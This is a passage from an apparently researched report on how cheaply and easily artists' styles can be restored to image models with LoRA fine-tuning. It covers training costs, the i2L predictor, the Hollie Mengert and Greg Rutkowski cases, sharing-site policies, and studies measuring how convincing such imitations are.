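Civitai measured 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per step on the 4B model with a set of 10 pictures, and 0.3 to 0.6 on the 9B model. A full run therefore takes 3 to 10 minutes on 4B and 10 to 30 minutes on 9B. Civitai doesn't name the GPU, but given these speeds, it probably used a data-centre GPU, smaller pictures than in the Hugging Face guide, or both.

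Other sites charge far more for the same model:

| Service | Base model | Price of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | FLUX.2 klein 4B | 500 Buzz |
| Civitai | FLUX.2 klein 9B | 1,000 Buzz |
| MuAPI | Qwen-Image | $4.00 |
| MuAPI | FLUX.2 klein 9B | $8.00 |
| MuAPI | FLUX.2 klein 4B | $9.00 |

MuAPI's prices can't simply follow the computing cost, because it charges more for the 4B model than for the 9B one, and more for either than for Qwen-Image, which is larger than both. At the speed in the Hugging Face guide, 1,000 steps on a rented 4090 cost 24 cents, while MuAPI charges $4.50. Customers are mostly paying to avoid setting up the training themselves.

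fal's *Flux 2 Klein 4B Base Trainer* has a still higher price, but for a different product. It trains LoRAs that edit an existing picture, and with one reference image the formula comes to $9.71 per 1,000 steps. It isn't a fair guide to the price of an ordinary style LoRA.

### Predicting a LoRA without a training run

Every method so far runs a new optimisation for each style. In June 2026, Duan and Chen presented i2L (image-to-LoRA), a network that takes one or more reference pictures and outputs the LoRA's weights in a single forward pass.

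1. **Image encoder.** An existing network called SigLIP2 divides each reference picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Duan and Chen kept all these vectors instead of averaging them into one, because a style may lie in local texture as well as in the palette or composition. The vectors from several pictures form one long list.
2. **LoRA queries.** The predictor has one learned vector, called a query, for every row of matrix A and every column of matrix B in each layer. With L layers and rank k, that makes 2kL queries. A rank-4 LoRA on 190 matrices, like the Mucha one, would need 1,520.
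3. **Transformer.** The queries and the patch vectors pass through a transformer together. Each query can draw on any part of any reference picture and also on the other queries, so the predictor can coordinate its changes to different layers.
4. **Decoding heads.** A small pair of matrices turns each query's output into the numbers for its row or column.

For row m of matrix A in layer ℓ, the last stage is

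A_ℓ[m, :] = D_ℓ · C_ℓ · h_ℓ,m

where h_ℓ,m is the transformer's output for that query. C_ℓ first shrinks it to a shorter vector, and D_ℓ then expands this to the width of the layer. Each layer has a pair for A and another for B. A single matrix in place of each pair would make the predictor far too large, and splitting it in two saves parameters in the same way as LoRA itself does.

To train the predictor, Duan and Chen inserted its LoRA into the frozen base model and measured how well the result could reconstruct a picture. The newer models use a slightly different form of the noise loss, called flow matching:

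L = E ‖v_θ+G(R)(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

- R is the set of reference pictures, and G(R) is the LoRA that the predictor makes from them.
- x₀ is random noise and x₁ is the latent of a target picture.
- x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ is a mixture of the two. Here t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean latent.
- v is the denoiser's estimate of the direction from the noise to the picture, x₁ − x₀.
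- θ stands for the base model's weights, as before, and c comes from a caption of the target picture.

Training passes the error back through the base model and the inserted LoRA but updates only the predictor. The target picture shares only its style with the references, so a LoRA that copies their subjects increases the loss. Duan and Chen took about a million such examples from the MegaStyle-1M collection and enlarged the pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

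They also found a way to strengthen the style when the model draws. Image models commonly make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. i2L uses a different LoRA for each estimate:

v̂ = v_neg + s · (v_pos − v_neg)

v_pos uses the prompt and the LoRA predicted from the references. v_neg uses an empty prompt and a LoRA predicted from a plain grey picture, and s sets how far to exaggerate. The difference now includes the style as well as the prompt, so a larger s brings out both. In Duan and Chen's examples this made outlines, faint textures and lighting more visible.

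Training the i2L predictor took about seven days on eight A100s, or 1,344 GPU-hours, which comes to $1,868 at $1.39 an hour. Duan and Chen repeated the training for each of three base models (Z-Image, FLUX.2 klein 4B and HiDream-O1), so the total was about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $5,600. Training one predictor costs as much as training about 4,300 separate LoRAs at 43 cents each, but Duan and Chen have released all three predictors, so other users don't have to pay for training. They don't report how long a prediction takes, but a single pass through a network of this kind should take seconds on a modern GPU and cost well under a cent.

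The i2L test used 1,000 sets held out of training from the same collection, each with four reference pictures and a prompt. The prompt score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the style score measures how well it matches a written description of the style. The overall score puts these two and five measures of visual appeal and human preference on a common scale, then averages all seven. The table leaves out five older or weaker methods.

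| Method | Prompt score | Style score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 6.70 | 23.83 | −1.18 |
| InstantStyle | 30.90 | 22.65 | 0.27 |
| MegaStyle-FLUX | 33.13 | 22.99 | 0.43 |
| i2L on HiDream-O1 | 34.71 | 21.13 | 0.66 |
| i2L on Z-Image | 34.29 | 25.53 | 1.02 |
| i2L on FLUX.2 klein | 33.58 | 25.57 | 1.08 |

All three versions of i2L scored better overall than every competing method, but on style alone, the HiDream-O1 version scored worse than five of the eight competitors.

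The comparison doesn't include LoRAs trained separately for each style, the method i2L is meant to replace, so the scores don't show whether a predicted LoRA is as good as one that takes half an hour to train. Training 100 ordinary LoRAs for that test would cost only $43, at 43 cents each. The base models also differ, so part of i2L's lead may come from newer models that produce better images in general.

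The style score is another weakness when the goal is to match an individual artist. A written description such as "loose watercolour with muted greens" fits hundreds of illustrators, so a picture could match it perfectly and still look nothing like the reference artist's work.

### One style compared with pretraining

Sources disagree about how much computation went into pretraining Stable Diffusion 2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives 200,000 hours on A100s, while O'Connor put the total at more than a million. The model card's figure appears under the heading "Stable Diffusion v1", but Stability AI probably updated the number and forgot the heading, since the card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives 150,000 hours.

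Other figures in the model card allow a rough check. The company trained on 256 A100s with 2,048 pictures per step, or eight per GPU, and version 2.0's base model took 1.4 million steps. If the total was 200,000 GPU-hours, the run lasted about 33 days and each step took two seconds. A million GPU-hours would mean 163 days and ten seconds per step, which is very slow for eight pictures on an A100. The lower figure is therefore more believable for the base model alone. The higher one may include later variants, such as those for larger pictures and for filling in missing parts, as well as experiments and failed runs.

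At the August 2026 price, the 200,000 A100-hours of pretraining would cost $278,000. The 14-cent LoRA on version 2.1 costs about a two-millionth of that, and even the highest estimate above, $1.22, is less than a 200,000th. The ratio is similar for processor time: Ahn and colleagues' DreamBooth run on a single painting took 300 seconds on an A100, and pretraining used 2.4 million times as much A100 time.

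| Training | A100-hours | Cost at $1.39 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 base model | 200,000 | $278,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 150,000 | $208,500 |
| i2L predictor for one base model | 1,344 | $1,868 |
| DreamBooth on one painting | 0.083 | $0.12 |

It is also expensive for a developer to correct a base model for everyone at once. Microsoft lists 210,000 extra steps for version 2.1. At two seconds per step on 256 GPUs, that is about 30,000 GPU-hours, or $41,500. The real cost was probably higher because these steps used larger images.

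The ratio is two million to one because restoring a style doesn't require repeating the base model's pretraining. Users download the pretrained model for free and pay only for the small amount of further training that adds the style.

A user who restores an artist's style by fine-tuning uses about as much computation on it as pretraining would have. If pretraining had used LAION's full collection, an artist with 300 pictures in it would account for only about 37 seconds of the 200,000 A100-hours. The true share was larger because the collection was filtered. If a billion pictures remained, it would be 3.6 minutes, not far from the five minutes of the DreamBooth run. A developer that leaves out one artist therefore saves almost no computation.

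## The skill needed, and what shared files change

Training a style often costs about 50 cents, so the price stops few people, but a lack of skill might stop more. The skill needed depends on whether a person runs a training script, uses a program or website that runs one for them, or downloads a file that someone else has trained.

| Route | What the person must know | What the person must decide |
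|---|---|---|
| Running a training script | How to use a command line, install software libraries that work together, and make sense of error messages | Base model, pictures, captions, rank, learning rate, picture size, number of steps, which saved version to keep |
| Using a graphical tool or hosted trainer | How to upload pictures and fill in a form | Base model, pictures, trigger word, which saved version to keep, and whether to change the default settings |
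| Downloading a finished file | Which base model the file fits and where to put it | What to prompt and how strongly to apply the style |

### Running a training script

Google announced DreamBooth on 26 August 2022 but kept its code private because people might use it to make misleading pictures, so someone else had to write a training script. According to Baio's *Invasive Diffusion*, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, published a free version for Stable Diffusion 11 days after the announcement.

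People who run such scripts need some experience with software, but they don't need to understand the noise formula or low-rank matrices. The libraries have to be compatible with one another and with the GPU, and the captions have to be in the format the script requires. If the GPU runs out of memory, the user has to know which settings reduce memory use.

Choosing good settings takes more judgement, and the advice keeps changing. A hobbyist published *A Fresh Approach*, a guide to training LoRAs for SDXL, in August 2023, and has since rewritten large parts of it, removing the original advice for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and adding newer training methods. Someone who learned to train LoRAs in 2023 has therefore had to relearn part of the craft. The hobbyist also warns that the guide reflects one person's opinions and experience.

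### Using a graphical tool or hosted trainer

Graphical tools and hosted trainers come with default settings that work reasonably well. The notebook that Baio used in 2022 was an early example. Rukavina, another blogger, tried it immediately after reading Baio's article. He followed a video tutorial, trained on 18 photographs of himself, and was generating new portraits an hour later, as he described in *The Frightening Essence of our AI-Distilled Selves*. Start-ups such as Astria and Avatar AI were already selling this service.

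The best evidence on tutorials and hardware comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study of models that depict real people. It examined models on Civitai and Hugging Face, their descriptions, and online tutorials. Civitai's guidance recommended 20 to 30 pictures for a FLUX LoRA. Many makers said they had used as few as 20, although some of the most popular models used around 200. The study found scores of tutorials, including a YouTube video that advertised training in as little as 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

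The 15-minute figure is only a claim from the video, since Hawkins and colleagues didn't train any models themselves. It is optimistic but not absurd, because Hugging Face's Mucha training run on a 24 GB card took under 45 minutes.

The study covers likenesses, not artistic styles, and the two may require different skills. The software works the same way for both, but almost anyone can see whether a portrait looks like the right person. It probably takes a better eye to notice that a LoRA reproduces an illustrator's colours but not the way they draw hands.

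A hosted trainer can't replace the user's eye for the artist's style or determine which pictures belong in the training set. Duan and Chen's i2L, which predicts a LoRA without a training run, removes most of the remaining settings, but the user still has to choose the reference pictures.

### Choosing the pictures: Hollie Mengert's illustrations

Hollie Mengert is an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. In late October 2022, a few weeks before Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, friends and fans wrote to tell her that someone had made an AI model of her style. A Reddit user called MysteryInc152 had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations with DreamBooth and released the result under an open licence. Users added "holliemengert artstyle" to their prompts to get the style.

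Baio interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*. MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in New Brunswick, Canada. Kalu wanted to make comic books, which would have taken him years to draw alone, but had struggled to get a consistent 2D style out of Stable Diffusion. He first tried a hypernetwork, a small extra network that modifies the model's attention layers, without much success, and then got the results he wanted with DreamBooth.

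Kalu hadn't known Mengert's work before. Another Reddit user had been getting poor results fine-tuning a model on it, and Kalu offered to help. He refined the set of images, trained for about 2.5 hours on a rented GPU for less than $2, and published the model the next day.

Both users could get the illustrations and the software, so the difference seems to come from how Kalu used them. The only change Baio mentions is to the image set, which suggests that choosing pictures was the scarce skill. But this is only one case, and Baio doesn't describe the other user's settings or which pictures Kalu dropped. Kalu's earlier experiments may also have taught him other things that helped.

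Kalu applied the same skill to another artist within days, releasing a second model trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III. He needed no drawing ability or long familiarity with either artist.

### Mengert's objections

Nobody had asked Mengert for permission, and she told Baio that she would have refused. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures, because she had made them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which owned them. She never posted those pictures herself without the clients' permission.

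The use of her name bothered her most. She said "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool". She could keep some distance from strange images people made with a general illustration model, but that was harder when they had typed her name to get them. She also thought the model picked up brush textures and some colours and shapes, which she considered the surface of her work, but failed at the expressive, relatable characters clients hire her for. Her complaint about the name therefore didn't depend on the imitation being good, since a poor one with her name on it could misrepresent her.

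Kalu believed the training was legal. He expected courts to find it fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some uses without permission, and he pointed out that nobody can copyright a style. On Reddit he argued that fine-tuning on one artist was morally no different from using Stable Diffusion at all, since the base model also threatened illustrators' jobs. When Baio pressed him, he was less certain and conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

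The day after talking to Kalu, Baio told him how Mengert had reacted. Kalu replied that it was fair enough. He had used her name so that he wouldn't seem to be hiding whose work he had trained on. Two minutes later he renamed the model from hollie-mengert-artstyle to Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that Mengert was not affiliated with it.

The new name affected only the web page. Kalu said he could no longer change the trigger word because the model had learned it during training. Anyone who already had the file could keep using it.

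Taking an artist's name off a model can also make the model harder for the artist to find. One LoRA on Civitai is titled "Dark Art Style", but the files saved during its training bear the name of the Italian painter Nicola Samorì, so a search for Samorì in the titles would miss it.

### One person trains, many people download

Kalu published the finished model, so others who wanted the style didn't have to repeat the work. Using someone else's LoRA takes very little skill. The website Weird Wonderful AI Art, for example, offers a newspaper-collage LoRA for SDXL with complete instructions that are only a few lines long. A user who has Stable Diffusion and the SDXL base model puts the LoRA in a particular folder and types "newspaper collage style" in the prompt. The file is 435 MB and downloads in about 35 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

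Some services don't require a download. Replicate runs models for its customers, and visitors can use hunterkamerman's *sdxl-lichtenstein*, a LoRA based on Roy Lichtenstein's art, through a web page there.

Many people can use a model that one person trained and shared. Hawkins and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", about 80% of which were LoRAs. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times, or about 433 times per model. If a typical model cost 50 cents to train, the training cost was about a tenth of a cent per download. The hundred most popular models averaged about 14,300 downloads each.

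These models had been uploaded by 2,804 people, so there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of the uploaders had shared just one model each, and one had shared 975. Some people will have downloaded many models, so there were fewer users than downloads. Styles may also attract more or less interest than celebrities.

Uploaders of the celebrity models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500. That is four cents per model, which doesn't cover the cost of training. Most makers presumably share their files for other reasons, so an artist can't count on low earnings to deter them.

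One person can also supply many styles. fal's collection for Krea 2, an image model from 2026, contains 1,503 style LoRAs, each with its own trigger phrase and code that users can copy. In fal's note on the collection, its creator says the styles came from pictures saved over the years, including some the creator had generated. Some LoRAs used around 5 images and others around 10. The creator doesn't call the results flawless, but says that results this good after so few steps were very hard to get on earlier models. If that is right, newer base models have made styles easier to train as well as to download.

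The trigger phrases in this collection, such as "airy porcelain blue style", describe a look, so an illustrator whose work was among the saved pictures would have trouble finding out that it was there.

### The Greg Rutkowski LoRA

In July 2023, a Civitai user called Lykon published a LoRA that imitates Greg Rutkowski. Lykon explained that Rutkowski's name had been among the most common in prompts for version 1.5 and was now "mostly gone", and said of the LoRA, "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." The news site Decrypt reported on it, and Futurism followed with Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*.

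Lykon told Decrypt that an accurate and "immortal" depiction of Rutkowski's style was in everyone's best interest, but also said, "If he contacts me asking for removal, I'll remove this". So the LoRA would stay up unless Rutkowski found it and asked him to remove it, even though Rutkowski had already objected publicly to AI imitations.

Harrison Dupré presents the LoRA as a way around version 2.0, which she describes as Stability AI's response to Rutkowski's complaints. But Mostaque had denied that the company filtered out artists, and the LoRA was almost certainly not made for 2.0. Lykon's explanation mentions 1.5 but not 2.0, and the LoRA appeared eight months after 2.0, in the same month as SDXL 1.0. It may be the "Greg Rutkowski Inspired Style LoRA (SDXL)" listed on Civitai, since Harrison Dupré quotes the word "inspired" when describing Lykon's LoRA. A LoRA for SDXL doesn't work on version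 2.0.

Su and colleagues found that artists' names still worked in SDXL. Lykon's description is consistent with this because it covered only Rutkowski, whose name could easily have lost most of its effect while other artists' names kept theirs.

The LoRA was made for a new base model, not to repair version 2.0 as the headlines suggested. Rutkowski's name worked poorly in the new model, so one volunteer, Lykon, trained the style in for everyone who used it.

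Harrison Dupré predicted that removing Lykon's LoRA wouldn't prevent similar ones, and others did appear. Hevok (2023), in *Greg Rutkowski [Art Syle Capture] LoRA XL* released one for SDXL that November, with "Greg Rutkowski" as the trigger words. Hevok's description misspells the surname and calls Rutkowski, who is Polish, an American artist. Like Kalu, Hevok evidently didn't need to know much about the artist. The Hugging Face model page *GregRutkowskiStyle* hosts another LoRA, which its maker trained on Civitai with 111 images and which needs no trigger word.

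### What sharing sites allow

Large sharing sites have stricter rules about people's faces than about their art. In *Policy Update* (22 May 2025), Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images that depict real people, even harmless ones. It needed to do this to continue talks with potential payment processors. The ban would cover a LoRA that draws Greg Rutkowski's face, but not one that only imitates his paintings.

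Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including consent to how others represent people's "identities and expressions". An artist could argue that a style is a form of expression. But the rule that Hawkins and colleagues quote from the company's policy requires consent from "the people represented", and a LoRA that generates images of dragons in an artist's style doesn't represent the artist in the ordinary sense.

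Artists are on firmer ground with copyright, though they have to make the case themselves. Hugging Face bans content that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an archive of companies' terms. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. Under this policy, a dispute goes through these steps:

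1. The artist sends Hugging Face a takedown notice claiming infringement.
2. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification.
3. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the artist, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

This procedure works better against copied pictures than copied styles. A LoRA file contains weights, not pictures, and, as Kalu pointed out, copyright doesn't protect a style. The artist would have to argue that training on particular works infringed their copyright, and might have to go to court to keep the file offline. Mengert's clients owned some of the pictures in the training set, and they would normally have had to make the complaint about those themselves.

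In *Copyright infringement*, the artist Bwant reported that a Hugging Face user had trained a model on Bwant's work as part of a harassment campaign, and attached two images. A staff member invited the uploader to respond and told Bwant to send a takedown notice if the two couldn't settle the matter. Staff didn't take the model down on the basis of the complaint alone, even though it alleged harassment. The uploader offered to remove the model if there was "a legitimate copyright infringement" and asked how Hugging Face usually handles such cases.

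Another complaint was about reputation. In *Ethical issue(s)*, SorenTheTraditionalArtist reported a model based on the work of an artist called Urakata, who had asked for its removal. According to the complaint, the model's operator had harassed and impersonated Urakata for years, and people were confusing the two. A copyright notice is a poor remedy for this, because most of the alleged harm came from the impersonation.

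Smaller sites may have no specific rule about styles either. Arc en Ciel is a German site for sharing models. Its *Terms of Service*, updated in May 2026, mention LoRAs but not artists' styles. Uploaders must promise that they have the necessary rights and that their content doesn't infringe anyone else's. The site may disable downloads, remove files or suspend accounts.

Adobe has a much stricter rule, but it applies to finished pictures. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans artists' names from the titles, keywords and prompts of AI-generated images on its marketplace. It also bans phrases such as "in the style of". But a LoRA can imitate an artist without these words. Someone using *GregRutkowskiStyle* could prompt for a knight in a snowy forest without typing Rutkowski's name.

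### What removal can do

Civitai's ban on models of real people is the best available evidence of what happens when a large site removes models. Uploaders could still retrieve their own files for a short time. Other users had started organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first said that payment companies were pressuring it. They downloaded models and reuploaded them elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

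The ban still had an effect. Civitai blocked access to many models sooner than the archivists had expected, and one archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", according to 404 Media. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face equal about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Other sites and private collections may hold more, so the share that survived is probably higher. But someone who wanted a particular model could no longer assume that a search would find it.

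The original uploaders could also publish their models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* predicted that the ban would hamper people who make such porn "at least temporarily".

Sites can enforce a rule more thoroughly by checking models at upload. Civitai prohibits photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for generating child sexual abuse material. A check for artists' styles would be harder to build, because Civitai would have to decide whose style a LoRA imitates, even when its maker leaves out the artist's name.

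An artist who gets a style LoRA taken down may also find the same file on another site. Sharing sites often publish a hash for each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that users can recognise exact copies. Hevok's Rutkowski LoRA has the hash 9A5C714EAD, which also appears on another site, diffus.me, under the same title, *Greg Rutkowski [Art Syle Capture] LoRA XL*. Rutkowski would have to complain to each site separately to get both copies removed. Neither site can delete the copies on users' own computers, which keep working offline for anyone who also has SDXL.

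## How closely the restored style matches the artist's

A 50-cent training run is a bargain only if the pictures pass for the artist's style. Lykon called the Rutkowski LoRA "close enough", but the verdict can vary widely depending on who or what judges the likeness. Researchers have used a network's score, lay viewers and artists.

### The CSD score

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced the CSD score in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They define style as the overall characteristics of a picture that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushstrokes, composition and perspective. Verma and colleagues used the score to find their imitation thresholds. For two pictures a and b, it is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, each of 768 numbers, that the Contrastive Style Descriptor produces:

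CSD(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

Here f(a) is the network's vector for picture a. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Somepalli and colleagues trained the network in these steps:

1. They took 12 million LAION pictures with high scores for visual appeal and searched the captions for artists, media and movements. After removing duplicates, they had 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags.
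2. They started from the image half of OpenAI's CLIP, which already recognised a great deal about pictures.
3. They trained it to give similar vectors to pictures that share a tag. For pictures i and j with a tag in common, the loss is L = −log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)]. Here s_ij is the pair's CSD score, k runs over the other pictures in the batch, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences in score count. The loss falls as i moves closer to j than to the rest.
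4. They added a similar loss for two altered copies of the same picture. The program flips, rotates or resizes the copies but leaves their colours and sharpness alone, because changing those would change the style.

They then tested the network on paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt. For 65% of the test paintings, the network's closest match in the rest of the collection was by the same artist, compared with 0.09% for guessing. Many errors were between painters with similar styles, such as Monet and Sisley. In a smaller test, 30 people without art training had to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one, and did worse than most of the networks.

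Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 96 artists and scored how closely they matched the average vector of each artist's real work. After looking through the results, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 means it is clearly present. Rutkowski scored low on version 2.1, although version 1.4 had captured the style. The researchers took this as a sign that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski's work from the training data, which Mostaque had denied.

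### Where the score misleads

Fixed thresholds only work if a given score means the same thing for every artist. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked this on 1,799 real artworks by 91 artists, using a simple difference:

g = w − c

For each artist, w is the median score across pairs of the artist's own works. Frochte also calculated the median score between the artist's works and those of each other artist, and c is the highest of these medians. If g is negative, the artist's works typically look more like another artist's than like each other.

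The difference was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Isaac Levitan's landscapes score 0.289 with one another but 0.319 with those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian realist. Francisco Goya's works score 0.780 with one another, so a mediocre imitation of Goya could easily score higher against Goya's works than a genuine Levitan does against Levitan's. With so few works per artist, only two of the 23 results were clearly below zero, but Frochte found the same pattern in two much larger collections.

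Frochte also trained LoRAs for eight historical artists on FLUX.1-dev, at rank 32 for 3,000 steps. The table shows how often a generated picture scored closer to the intended artist than to any of the other 90.

| Artist | Artist's name in the prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tōshūsai Sharaku | 65% | 100% |
| John William Godward | 6% | 96% |
| Ivan Shishkin | 11% | 63% |
| Claude Monet | 0% | 15% |
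| Hokusai | 0% | 8% |
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | 0% | 0% |
| Frederic Leighton | 0% | 0% |
| Isaac Levitan | 0% | 0% |

Three of the LoRAs scored zero, which would mean complete failure if taken literally, but Frochte looked at the pictures and found that they visibly reproduced the artists' palettes, composition and brushwork. These three artists' real works also score closer to another artist's. A correction for crowded regions of the vector space raised the share of pictures that scored closer to Kyōsai than to Sharaku from 12% to 78%, but it barely improved the results for Leighton or Levitan.

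The LoRAs that did well may also match the artist's style less closely than the table suggests. Frochte prompted them with descriptions of the artist's real works, but used neutral subjects when testing the artist's name alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from matching the subjects of the artist's work rather than its style.

The score can also differ from human judgments. For *World Editing* (2026), nine people judged whether 40 computer-generated textures matched a video game's art style. A texture that most of them accepted had a 54% chance of getting a higher CSD score than one they rejected, barely better than a coin toss. Game textures differ greatly from paintings, but the result is a reason not to rely on the score alone. Su and colleagues found that style descriptors carry over to new cases better when an artist's style is pronounced.

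### Lay viewers' ratings on Stable Diffusion 2.1

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* reports the most direct test of restoring a missing style to version 2.1. Before testing protection tools, Hönig, Rando and colleagues measured how well imitation works on unprotected pictures.

Hönig and colleagues chose ten artists. Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Edvard Munch, Edward Hopper and Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva were the five historical ones. The other five were contemporary, and the researchers confirmed by eye that version 2.1 couldn't imitate any of these five by name. One of them, Stas Voloshin, had published all the pictures in question after LAION-5B was released, so the base model can't have learned from them.

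These are the 18-picture runs mentioned earlier. Each artist's run used 2,000 steps, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.000005, and took 40 minutes on an RTX A6000. The runs used full fine-tuning, so a LoRA trained on the same pictures might do somewhat better or worse.

Each fine-tuned model then generated one picture for each of ten prompts. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, compared these pictures with samples of the artist's work. They rated how successfully each picture mimicked the artist's style on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful".

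Hönig and colleagues report that the imitation was successful in over 70% of the comparisons. They don't say whether this includes the middle answer, "somewhat successful". If it does, the share of fully successful imitations is lower.

Hönig and colleagues single out one contemporary artist, A1, whose style the model imitated poorly even from unprotected work. They don't explain why. They also inspected some of the other pictures by eye and found many in which the model hadn't matched the artist's style.

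Lay raters aren't very reliable judges. When Hönig and colleagues piloted their main study, the raters' answers were barely better than random. The researchers then added a training session and control questions, and rejected anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right. They describe these checks for the main study but not for the ratings of unprotected imitations.

Generating a picture took about 15 seconds on the same GPU, so a user can quickly make several and keep the best. If each picture had an independent 70% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one good imitation 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). For an artist like A1, extra attempts would help less, because the model fails at that style more consistently.

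### Artists' ratings of unprotected imitations

In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than a thousand artists, mostly professionals. They showed them original works by 23 artists alongside imitations from models trained on unprotected work. 77% of respondents considered the imitations successful or very successful, another 19% somewhat successful, and fewer than 5% unsuccessful. Several said they could spot differences up close but doubted that the public would.

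Four working artists lent Shan and colleagues between 26 and 34 private pieces each. The researchers trained on 80% of each set, about 21 to 27 pictures, for 3,000 steps. They had checked that none of these pieces were in public training datasets, although the base model may have been trained on other work by the same artists.

In a separate test, artists saw four imitations beside four originals and rated how well the Glaze tool had protected the original artist. When the imitations came from unprotected work, the raters judged the protection successful or very successful in only 4.6% of ratings for living artists and 4.2% for historical ones. From these figures, Shan and colleagues report that over 95% of respondents rated the imitation a success. That overstates the result, because the 95% includes anyone who thought the protection was "somewhat successful".

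The base model made a large difference. With DALL·E-mega, a weaker open model, raters judged the protection successful about 30% of the time even though none had been applied, presumably because the imitations were poor.

It is not certain which version of Stable Diffusion the Glaze figures describe. The paper names version 2.1, but the training code the team later shared with Hönig and colleagues used version 1.5 and DreamBooth.

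### Why the success rates differ

| | Lay ratings | Artists' survey | Artists' four-picture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hönig and colleagues | Shan and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
| Question | Did the picture mimic the style? | Did the model mimic the style? | Did the protection work? |
| Imitations per rating | One | Examples from several artists | Four |
| Reported success of imitation | Over 70% | 77%, or 96% with "somewhat" | Over 95% |

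How closely Hönig and colleagues' result matches the artists' survey depends on whether they included the middle answer. Their result is close to the survey's 77% if they left it out, but far from the comparable figure of 96% if they included it. In the four-picture test, the middle answer automatically counts in favour of the imitation, because the question is about the protection.

The number of pictures shown also affects how people judge the match, because someone looking at four can be persuaded by the best two, while a single picture has to convince on its own. Hönig and colleagues criticise the design of the Glaze study on similar grounds, as one which doesn't account for models that can't reliably imitate an artist in the first place.

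The studies also used different kinds of prompts. Shan and colleagues took theirs from captions of the artist's own works, so the imitations showed subjects that the artist paints. Hönig and colleagues used the same ten prompts for every artist, including a piano, a golden apple and a feathered car. Likeness is harder to judge when the artist never painted the subject, as with a feathered car in Hopper's style. But users of a style LoRA often want such subjects, so this test is more realistic.

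Finally, the raters were different people. Artists probably notice more faults than lay viewers, which should lower their ratings. But the artists' survey also asked about the threat AI poses to their jobs, and worried respondents may have been more likely to judge a copy successful.

### Colour and brushwork without character

Hollie Mengert thought the model trained on her illustrations reproduced the surface of her work but not its characters. Other artists could raise the same objection about expressions, poses or design choices.

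The 70% figure can't resolve this objection. Hönig and colleagues told raters to ignore content and judge only style, and the only person in their ten prompts was an astronaut riding a horse, so a model could pass the test without drawing a face. The CSD score can't resolve it either, because CSD is trained to treat a picture and its upside-down copy as having the same style. The artists in the Glaze survey saw whole pictures and could have marked them down for lifeless characters, but a single overall rating doesn't show whether they did.

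Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, tested the objection more directly by giving each of four illustrators a model fine-tuned on their own style and interviewing them about the results. The illustrators found that it copied "aesthetic fragments" but missed the quality that emerges when the parts of their style work together. The model also had trouble separating style from content. This supports Mengert's view, though the sample is small and the illustrators have a stake in the answer.

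The illustrators also thought the copies of each other's work were more successful than the copies of their own. They may know their own work better or be more protective of it. The difference helps explain the high ratings in the Glaze survey, where artists were mostly judging copies of other people's work.

The painter Alan Kenny told Ren and colleagues that he saw himself "very strongly" in imitations of his style, but he considered their composition weak.

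For some artists, style and subject may be hard to separate. Somepalli and colleagues asked version 2.1 for a dog in the style of artists it could already imitate well. The more alike an artist's own paintings were, the more the resemblance to the artist's style tended to weaken, with a correlation of 0.568. A model may therefore have learned the streets as part of the style of a painter of Paris streets, which would make that style harder to apply to a dog.

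### Imitations by newer models

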